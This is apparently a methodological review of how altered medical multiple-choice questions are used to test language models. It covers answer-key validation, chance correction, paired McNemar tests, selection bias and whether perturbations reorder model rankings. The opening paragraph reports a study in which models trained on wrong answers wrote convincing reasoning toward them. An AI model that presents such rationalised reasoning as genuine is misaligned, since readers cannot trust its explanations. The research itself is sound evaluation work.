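A model can write a convincing argument for an answer it has memorised, so reasoning that reads well doesn't rule out memorisation. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight reasoning models to associate particular questions with wrong answers. The models often gave those answers and wrote reasoning that led to them. This was most common in distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's reasoning. The training was far more deliberate than ordinary contamination.

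An unfaithful chain of thought does not prove that the model recalled the answer. A model does a lot of computation before it writes its first word and may work out the diagnosis then, much as an experienced doctor recognises a newborn's harmless foot deformity at a glance and explains it afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a direct path from prompt to answer that bypasses the chain, and both recall and unwritten reasoning can take it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, so accuracy can't be used to tell which path a model took.

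Chain edits seem likely to have the memorisation problem because they leave the question unchanged. A model that remembers the answer to a question will still remember it when only the chain has changed. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that leaving the question alone is what frees chain edits of the problem.

To distinguish recall from unwritten reasoning, a test needs to edit the case so that a different answer becomes correct, as well as corrupt the written chain of reasoning. If a model ignores the corrupted chain but switches to the correct answer when the patient's disease changes, it is using the case, regardless of what it writes. If it keeps the old answer after both edits, it is relying on memory or on a typical pattern. The audit edited both chains and questions, but almost none of its question edits made a different answer correct, so it could not make this comparison.

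## Checking altered questions and measuring the drop

An accuracy drop can be interpreted only if every altered question has exactly one correct answer and the answer key lists it. Someone has to check this before running any models.

### Who checks the questions

A program can check very little about an altered question. The script that Sánchez Salido and colleagues used only matched wording, so it could not determine whether a remaining distractor was defensible. According to *MedQA-MM* (2026), edits written by a language model can change a question's fluency, plausibility or difficulty as well as the intended cue. Experts who reviewed the augmented questions and options in *MedXpertQA* (2025) found 399 text questions with options that did not apply and 73 with inconsistent information.

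Automatic deletion is no more reliable. In a separate test on open-ended health conversations, Afrasyab used a program to delete the second half of the user's last message, then audited 33 of the shortened conversations. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that required no clinical decision.

Bedi and colleagues relied on one clinician, who accepted 68 of 100 altered questions, so we can't tell how much a second reviewer would have disagreed. Xu and colleagues had two clinicians review 197 edited questions, and the two disagreed a lot about whether the correct answer had shifted. Their agreement was 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They never agreed that an edit had clearly made another answer correct, so they mostly disagreed about which questions had become ambiguous.

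For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three clinicians independently judged 100 answers in the key, and all three gave the same verdict on 90. The final count was 96 correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. But the clinicians could see the listed answer while they judged it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The physicians who re-rated MedQA for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) answered each question first, then saw the key and could change their answers. They could also mark several options as correct, which makes it possible to find a second defensible answer.

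### Questions that ask for the best answer

NOTA substitution can invalidate a question that asks for the best test or treatment, because another choice may become reasonable once the best one is removed. For example, if the deleted answer is a CT scan for a suspected lung clot, the remaining choices may include a ventilation–perfusion scan, which doctors use when a patient can't have the CT.

Reviewers can catch this by judging separately whether each remaining option is acceptable for this patient, without seeing the old answer. If any option is acceptable, the researchers can replace it or drop the question. If they change a distractor, they have to change it in the original version too, so that the two versions differ only in the intended alteration.

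### Errors in the original answer key

Some questions are faulty before anyone alters them. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found faulty questions in both MedMCQA and MedQA. One MedMCQA question, about the angle of a dental blade, had only the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its options, and one MedQA question referred to a missing summary. Medical students working on *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed a question from another benchmark because its answer key listed the ninth cranial nerve, instead of the fifth, as the nerve for chewing.

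Answer keys are doubted most on the hardest questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) covers 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. On 97 of the 319, neither of two clinicians chose the answer in the key. The key may be wrong, the questions may just be difficult, or the British-trained clinicians may follow different guidelines from those used in the American exam.

Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer key for 612 questions from their four benchmarks, without showing it the tested models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every flagged question. The table shows the faults that remained after both steps.

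| Questions | Audited | Faulty | Key wrong or outdated | Second defensible answer | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the 125 faulty questions raised every model's score by two to three points. Much of that rise was inevitable, since every model had missed 65 of them. No clinician has confirmed the faults.

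The effect of a faulty key on the accuracy drop depends on the fault. If the key is wrong and the edit preserves the answer, a sound reasoner loses the point on both versions, so both scores are too low but the drop is about right. A second defensible answer distorts the drop more when "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces the listed answer. A sound reasoner might choose the listed answer half the time on the original question, but after the substitution it chooses the other defensible answer every time and loses the point. If 5% of the questions are like this, accuracy falls by 2.5 points without any failure of reasoning.

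*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), which audits a benchmark of medical calculations, proposes keeping unanswerable questions and changing their correct answer to "not available", so that they test whether a model declines to answer.

### Clinical plausibility

A question can have exactly one correct answer and still describe a case no doctor would meet. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, published up to September 2025, that tested how well language models handle altered inputs in medical applications.

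Nineteen of the studies (58%) involved experts from the relevant field. Ten used them only to design the test, eight for both design and assessment, and one only for assessment. Five more involved people whose training did not fully match the topic, and nine involved no experts.

Only 11 studies used situations that could plausibly arise in routine care, while 19 used implausible situations and three used a mix. Even among studies with matched experts, only eight of 19 used plausible situations. The review sorts the studies that used implausible situations into three types.

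| Type | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | Asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is correct |
| Workflow violation | 3 | Replacing medical terms with a mask symbol, where a real record would say "not documented" |
| Attribute mutation | 1 | Swapping the patient's sex without a clinical reason |

The first type is very broad. It includes both instructions hidden in medical images and the irrelevant sentences that Vishwanath and colleagues added to MedQA questions. It also includes BiasMedQA and MedFuzz, while mARC-QA is classed as plausible. Two physicians did the sorting, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge was partly subjective.

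Altered questions need to be plausible if a study uses them to predict mistakes in a clinic, but not if it uses them to test for memorisation. A memorisation test can therefore include the option "none of the other answers", even though real patients don't come with a list of options.

### Correcting for guessing

Unlike percentage points and relative loss, Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky guesses, so blind guessing scores 0. The table gives kappa for three models from the NOTA test on the English MMLU, assuming four options per question.

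| Model | Accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative loss | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% to 29% | 11 | 28% | 0.20 to 0.05 |
| o3-mini | 89% to 65% | 24 | 27% | 0.85 to 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% to 9% | 57 | 86% | 0.55 to −0.21 |

Llama and o3-mini had similar relative losses, but Llama lost most of its above-chance score, while o3-mini kept more than half. Sánchez Salido and colleagues advise against calculating percentage losses from kappa because kappa can fall below zero. By that calculation, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have lost 139% of its score. Reporting kappa before and after the change is better.

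Correcting for chance matters most when an alteration changes the number of options. GPT-4's accuracy fell 5.5 percentage points when MedBullets questions gained a fifth option, but its kappa fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. But kappa assumes blind guessing, so it corrects too little for a model that can rule out two options and guess among the rest.

### Comparing each question with its altered copy

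A model answers both versions of every question, so the analysis should compare the versions question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 90% to 88%, with 30 answers changing from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the analysis treats the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance. The paired standard error is only 0.6 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

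McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions, which a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. Of these, *b* go from right to wrong after the alteration and *c* go from wrong to right. If the alteration has no effect on accuracy, each discordant question is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) applies to Yiddish language models, calculates the probability that *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* and *c*.

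In Afrasyab's shuffling test, GPT-5.5 lost no correct answers and gained four on the first 100 questions, so *b* = 0 and *c* = 4. The chance that four fair coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five discordant answers in the same direction would give 0.063 and six would give 0.031, so the test needs at least six to reach significance.

Afrasyab also reports a 95% interval for the same result, a gain of 1 to 8 points, which excludes zero and seems to contradict the test. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and calculates the change each time. No question went from right to wrong, so no draw can show a loss. A draw shows no change only if it misses all four questions that went from wrong to right, which happens 1.7% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰). The interval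 cuts off 2.5% at each end, so zero falls just outside it. With so few changes between right and wrong, the exact test is more reliable.

Papers should always report the counts *b* and *c*. DeepSeek-R1 had six fewer correct answers after NOTA substitution, and Bedi and colleagues call the decline significant without giving the two counts. The exact p-value is 0.031 if the model lost six answers and gained none, but 0.070 if it lost seven and gained one.

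Studies that test many models and alterations also need to correct for the number of tests. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these analyses, applies a correction to a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

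### What a non-significant drop leaves open

A non-significant result may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect a drop. Suppose a model loses five correct answers and gains one on 68 questions. The p-value is 0.22, but accuracy falls by 5.9 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 13, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a serious one.

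To support a claim of robustness, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant, and then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a larger loss and one against a larger gain.

Afrasyab checked whether each model's score stayed within 5 points, in either direction, after shuffling. Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed. GPT-5.5 failed only because its score might have risen by more than 5 points. Only the limit on losses matters for judging whether shuffling harms a model, and GPT-5.5 met that limit easily. Afrasyab added the check after the study had begun and says so. A margin chosen in advance is more convincing because nobody can fit it to the results.

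A narrower margin requires more questions. If 5% of answers are discordant and the true drop is zero, a study needs about 170 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 1,070 with a margin of 2 points.

### Testing only questions the model got right

Some researchers, including Pan and colleagues, alter only questions that the model originally answered correctly. This selection creates a drop in accuracy even if the alteration does nothing.

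Suppose a model reliably answers 800 of 1,000 questions and has a 50% chance on each of the other 200, so its expected accuracy is 90%. On the first run it gets about 900 right, including about 100 by luck. The researcher keeps only those 900 questions and asks them again unchanged. The model gets the 800 right again but only about half of the lucky 100, so it scores about 850 out of 900, or 94.4%. Its starting score on these questions was 100% because only correctly answered questions were kept, so accuracy seems to have dropped by 5.6 points. If the researcher repeated all 1,000 questions, the expected drop would be zero, because the model would gain about as many lucky answers as it lost.

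Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly three times in a row reduces the false drop to about 1.5 points. Testing every question, including those the model answered incorrectly, removes it. If that is impractical, researchers can ask the model the selected questions again in their original form and use the second score as the baseline.

Selection by a clinician, as in Bedi and colleagues' study, doesn't depend on the models' answers, so it doesn't cause this bias. It does limit the result to the kind of question that passes review.

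### Checking intervals against the sample size

Readers can use a calculator to check the bootstrap intervals in Bedi and colleagues' table. Each bootstrap draw from 68 questions gives a drop that is a whole number of 68ths, so the ends of an interval should normally be whole numbers of 68ths too.

| Model | Drop (points) | Reported 95% interval | Endpoints as fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.82 | 2.70 to 18.92 | 2/74 and 14/74 |
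| o3-mini | 16.18 | 10.81 to 29.73 | 8/74 and 22/74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.47 | 17.57 to 39.19 | 13/74 and 29/74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.82 | 24.32 to 47.30 | 18/74 and 35/74 |
| GPT-4o | 36.76 | 28.38 to 51.35 | 21/74 and 38/74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.24 | 27.03 to 51.35 | 20/74 and 38/74 |

All twelve interval endpoints are multiples of 1/74, and none is a multiple of 1/68. Each interval's midpoint is 1 to 4 points above the reported drop. The article describes the method as bootstrapping in the text and as McNemar's test in the table note. Readers can disregard the intervals and still use the counts out of 68.

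### A protocol

A new perturbation test could follow these steps, in this order.

1. State the claim. "The model has memorised MedQA" and "the model loses less than 2 points when the options move" need different tests. Write down the main comparison, the margin and the result that would count against the claim before running anything.

2. Choose the alteration and its control. For NOTA substitution, the control is the same question with "none of the other answers" in place of a distractor. Every test also needs the unaltered questions asked twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the analysis finds a drop there, the fault is in the method.

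3. Validate the items. At least two clinicians should independently answer both versions before they see the key, and judge every option separately. If either version fails, drop the pair. At the acceptance rate in Bedi and colleagues' study, 1,070 sound questions would take about 1,570 candidates.

4. Fix the prompt. Use the same instructions, reasoning settings and token limit for both versions, and read a sample of responses to confirm that the grading program extracts the right letter. Record the exact model identifier and the date, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did, because providers update hosted models without notice.

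5. Repeat the runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first kind, and only more questions reduce the second.

6. Analyse in pairs. With one run per version, report *b*, *c* and the exact McNemar p-value. With several, average each question's results within each version and take the difference. A bootstrap should then resample whole questions, keeping all runs and rewordings of a question together. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are already 40% to 60% too small.

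7. Publish the items. Release both versions of every question with the key, the reviewers' verdicts and the models' full responses. Where copyright prevents this, give question numbers, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did for the MedBullets questions that every model missed. Keep some altered questions private, because future models may train on the published ones.

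## Whether altered questions change the ranking of models

If altering the questions lowers five models' scores by about the same number of points, a hospital choosing the best of the five would make the same choice from either set of scores. It would choose a different model only if the ranking changed.

An alteration can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. Suppose it makes a share *d* of the questions unanswerable, so that every model has to guess among four options on them. A model that scored *p* before would then score (1 − *d*)*p* + 0.25*d*. With *d* = 0.2, scores of 90%, 80% and 70% fall to 77%, 69% and 61%, in the same order. Two models swap places only if the leader loses more points than the other, by a margin larger than its original lead.

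A hospital cannot tell from the ranking alone whether any of the models is good enough to use. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on altered exam questions, and the best one lost 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish. They argue that medical use requires knowing the limits of a model's knowledge as well as its rank.

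### Kendall's tau, worked through on MedQA

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by checking, for every pair of models, whether the same model is ahead in both. If *C* pairs keep their order and *D* pairs reverse, out of *N* pairs, tau is (*C* − *D*)/*N*. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs reversed. When models tie, a variant called tau-b divides by √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)), where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

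Bedi and colleagues tested six models with NOTA substitution. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 kept their order, two reversed, and one was tied on the original questions. Kendall's tau-b between the original and altered rankings is therefore (12 − 2)/√(14 × 15), or 0.69. The article names three models differently in its text and its table, but swapping names between rows does not affect tau-b.

One of the two reversals was between the top two models. On the original questions, o3-mini led DeepSeek-R1 by 65 correct answers to 63, but after the substitution DeepSeek-R1 led by 57 to 54. Neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5 for the two-question lead and 0.25 for the three-question lead, even if every question on which the models differed had favoured the leader. The other reversal, between two standard models, also involved leads of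 three questions and two.

The clearest change in the table is between DeepSeek-R1 and one of the standard models. They tied on the original questions, but DeepSeek-R1 was 17 questions ahead after the substitution. This gap is significant however the two models' errors overlapped (p < 0.01), though it barely changes tau. The substitution broke a tie, but it did not show that the original order was wrong.

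### Sixteen models, four versions of the test

Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the same substitution on far more questions and tested 16 models. On the English MMLU, 98 of the 120 pairs of models kept their order, 21 reversed and one was tied, which gives a tau-b of 0.64. DeepSeek-R1-70B rose from eighth place to second, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from second to fifth. DeepSeek went from 14 points behind Claude to 20 points ahead, a change too large for sampling error to explain, since each score has a standard error of about half a point.

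Their published accuracies allow the same calculation for the Spanish MMLU and for both versions of the private university entrance exam.

| Question set | Tau-b | DeepSeek-R1-70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English (original) | 0.64 | 8th to 2nd | 2nd to 5th |
| MMLU, Spanish (translated) | 0.71 | joint 6th to 4th | 2nd to 5th |
| UNED-Access, English (translated) | 0.66 | 12th to 4th | 2nd to 5th |
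| UNED-Access, Spanish (original) | 0.71 | joint 5th to joint 3rd | 2nd to 5th |

Altering the questions changed the models' ranking about as much on the private exam as on the public benchmark, so memorised questions are not needed to explain the change. Claude fell by the same amount in all four versions.

DeepSeek rises much further in the ranking in English than in Spanish, but its original English scores look too low. It answered 60% of the private exam correctly in English and 77% in Spanish, although the questions are translations of each other and no other model's two scores differ by more than 4 points. The prompt or the grading may have lowered its English score. If so, it rose from eighth to second partly because its original score was too low.

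Some of the other changes in rank have little to do with ability. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 29% on the English MMLU, close to chance, but rose from 14th to joint eighth because several better models avoided "none of the other answers" and fell below chance. Leaving out Llama-2-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-R1-70B raises tau to 0.78.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues warn that the best models in standard tests may not be the ones that reason best. Claude's results fit this warning, but o3-mini came first in all four versions, both before and after the substitution, so a buyer who chose the top model would still have chosen well.

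### Rewording barely reorders MMLU

Rewording changes the order much less. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on reworded versions of MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. A language model produced two versions of each benchmark, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with the same words but different syntax, for example passive instead of active. In SQuAD, models find the answers in Wikipedia passages. AMEGA is a medical set of 135 open-ended questions about 20 patient cases, and an automatic grader scores the answers by how well they follow clinical guidelines.

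| Benchmark | Tau, synonyms (lower 95% limit) | Tau, syntax (lower 95% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 (0.93) | 0.99 (0.97) |
| SQuAD | 0.93 (0.83) | 0.87 (0.75) |
| AMEGA | 0.89 (0.80) | 0.87 (0.75) |

Kostić and colleagues call two rankings strictly equivalent if tau is above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it is above 0.8, and they also test whether tau is significantly above each threshold. On MMLU, the rankings were strictly equivalent whether the questions were reworded with synonyms or with changed syntax. On AMEGA, they were only moderately equivalent with synonyms, and they met neither standard with changed syntax.

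On MMLU, for example, the models' scores fell together. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average. The three leading models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 86.1%, 85.5% and 84.9% to 76.4%, 76.1% and 76.1%. Part of the loss probably comes from damaged questions. In the paper's example, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, becomes "Ladder of necessities", which makes the question harder for any model that knows the theory.

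If the alterations ruined some questions, that would also explain why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as a sign that these models are less robust there. A model that already scores near chance can't drop much further when a question is ruined. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 25.7% and lost only 0.9 points.

They describe leaderboards for complex tasks as brittle. The AMEGA results only weakly support that description, because 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 out of 50, and small changes are enough to reorder models with such close scores. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in all three versions.

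### Shuffled options, in 2024 and 2026

Much of the concern about unstable rankings goes back to *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 open-weight models on altered versions of MMLU and found that models moved by up to eight places. The models, which include Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old.

Shuffling the options gave a tau of 0.564. The paper describes a tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but this figure matches the ordinary tau calculated from the accuracies in its tables. The experiment used only three subjects, with about 300 questions in total. Each score had a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and ten of the 11 models scored between 29% and 42% before the shuffle, so much of the reordering could be due to chance.

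A stronger result comes from a test that put every correct answer in the full benchmark at the same letter. Tau was 0.455 when that letter was A, 0.527 when it was B or C, and 0.855 when it was D. With the answers at A, Llama2-7b, which tended to choose that letter, moved from last place to first as its accuracy rose from 41.8% to 66.4%. Tau stayed above 0.9 after minor changes to the prompt, such as ending it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

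Shuffling the answer options changed the ranking less in the surgical benchmark of Al-Naji and colleagues. Among 33 of their 35 models (all except Ministral-3-8B-Instruct and Meditron-7B), 500 pairs kept their order, 27 reversed and one became tied, giving a tau-b of 0.90. Thirteen of the 27 reversals involved Qwen2.5-32B, which fell from fourth to 13th, or TxGemma-9B-Chat, whose gain in accuracy is doubtful. Without these two models, tau-b is 0.94. However, both option orders were random, so this comparison is weak evidence of how shuffling would affect the ranking on a benchmark whose correct answers favour one letter.

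### Orders that nobody had established

Nananukul and Kejriwal place two DeepSeek V4 models (Pro and Flash) just behind Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, but the 95% confidence intervals of all four overlap on each of the four benchmarks. On MedQA, the Qwen and GPT models have identical scores and DeepSeek V4 Flash is nine questions behind. If these four models came out in a different order on an altered version, that would not overturn a ranking, because the original scores do not support one.

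The four models may still differ in quality even though their intervals overlap. They all answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might detect a difference too small for the intervals to show. Until one does, a buyer can reasonably treat the models as tied and choose on other grounds, such as price. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $3.29 per thousand correct answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.32.

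Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of questions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a general benchmark of 899 questions, repeatedly re-ranked the models on a random half of its questions. Among the top ten, tau between these rankings and the full ranking averaged 0.89, even though the wording of the questions was unchanged. Score differences below about 2 points were too small to tell models apart.

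Prompt wording can also change the ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rankings by overall score under different prompt wordings had an average tau of 0.683. Some models moved by as many as seven places, mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, while the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

These figures are not a direct baseline for perturbation tests. The altered questions cover the same topics as the originals, so a model that happens to be favored by those topics is favored in both versions. The two rankings can therefore agree closely even if both are wrong about how the models would rank on other questions. Tau between two runs of the unaltered questions would be a better baseline, but none of the studies above reports it.

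### Altered questions and different benchmarks

Model rankings also change when researchers switch to another benchmark, but those changes do not show the effect of altering questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal's scores for 14 models show how much rankings can differ between benchmarks when no questions are altered.

| MedQA ranking compared with | Questions in the other benchmark | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
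| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 0.77 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 0.27 |

The model rankings on MedBullets and MedQA agree only moderately, even though the questions are in the same style. The PubMedQA ranking hardly agrees with the MedQA ranking. Llama 3.1 8B was last on MedQA by almost 10 points but tied with DeepSeek V4 Flash on PubMedQA. Noise is part of the reason, since all 14 PubMedQA scores lie within 7 points of each other and each has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The task also differs, since PubMedQA provides the evidence with each question.

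The same caution applies to a result from Pan and colleagues. When they moved from MedQA to 192 cases from HealthBench, MedGemma rose in the ranking and GPT-4o dropped considerably. They suggest that developers have optimised models for particular benchmarks. That may be so, but HealthBench also asks for written replies instead of a choice between options. A model can do well on exams but leave out things a patient needs to hear, even if it wasn't tuned to either test. Showing that the exam questions caused the change in ranking would require altering them while keeping the multiple-choice format.

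### The alterations that reorder most

Among recent tests, NOTA substitution changes the ranking of models most, with tau between 0.64 and 0.71. Rewording MMLU and shuffling options that were already in random order change it least, with tau at 0.90 or above. In 2024, placing every correct answer at the same letter changed the ranking even more than NOTA substitution, but nobody would use such a test to choose a model.

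An alteration seems to change the ranking when it tests a trait that varies between models and that the original questions did not measure. Substituting synonyms makes the questions harder for all models. Substituting "none of the above" (NOTA) also tests how readily a model rejects all the other options, which varies widely among models with similar medical knowledge.

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, removing the answer options widened the gap between larger and smaller models from the same developer, but it also changed some rankings. The larger model led the smaller one by 10.1 points on average with the options and by 13.4 without them, and the gap grew in all six pairs. MedGemma 27B ranked fifth of the twelve main models with the options but fell behind Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick without them. It wrote almost no reasoning in that part of the test, so the set-up may have caused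 its drop.

Values of tau from different studies are only roughly comparable, because tau depends on which models are tested. Kostić and colleagues' models scored from 13% to 86% on MMLU, and no plausible rewording would put the weakest ahead of the strongest. Among the eight models that scored 80% or more, tau-b with synonyms was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for all the models. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer, who usually compares a few strong candidates.

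It would be wrong to read a low tau as proof that the altered ranking is the better one.

 

To decide between two rankings, one needs an outside standard, and for medical models that standard is how they perform in clinical work.

### Rankings and clinical performance

Medical benchmarks seldom come with evidence that their scores correlate with performance in clinical use. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes a checklist for benchmark developers that includes such evidence, and small-scale clinical validation is enough for full marks on that item. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes multiple-choice benchmarks as an early signal that experts increasingly consider insufficient for judging clinical readiness.

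The closest available comparisons use tasks that resemble clinical work. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) compares 14 models' accuracy ranking on medical benchmarks with their ranking on summarising clinical notes. The rank correlation (tau-b) was −0.297 (p = 0.16), so the exam ranking did not predict which models summarised best. With 14 models, a value this far from zero could easily arise by chance, so the negative sign is not good evidence that models with higher exam scores summarise worse.

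*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports results for ten models on 1,536 items written by physicians. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.997 for knowledge of guidelines, but only from 0.182 to 0.447 for scenarios based on real laboratory cases, and the models ranked differently at different levels of the benchmark. All ten models scored within 0.022 of one another on guidelines, so that ranking probably had little predictive value. In the real-world scenarios, models were fairly good at identifying clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at making recommendations (0.160). The abstract states that the findings do not establish clinical effectiveness.

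*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that six models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of real clinical cases, closely matched evaluators' judgments of their capability (R² = 0.97). However, the analysis fitted a flexible curve to only six points, which almost guarantees a high R². Also, a model that seems capable may still give bad advice.

None of these studies compares a ranking on altered exam questions with results in patient care, so there is no evidence yet that NOTA substitution or any other alteration is better than the original questions at identifying the best clinical models. Testing this would require more than a few models. With six models and no ties, a ranking that disagreed with the patient-care ranking on only two of the 15 pairs would still not agree with it significantly more than a random order would (two-sided p = 0.056).
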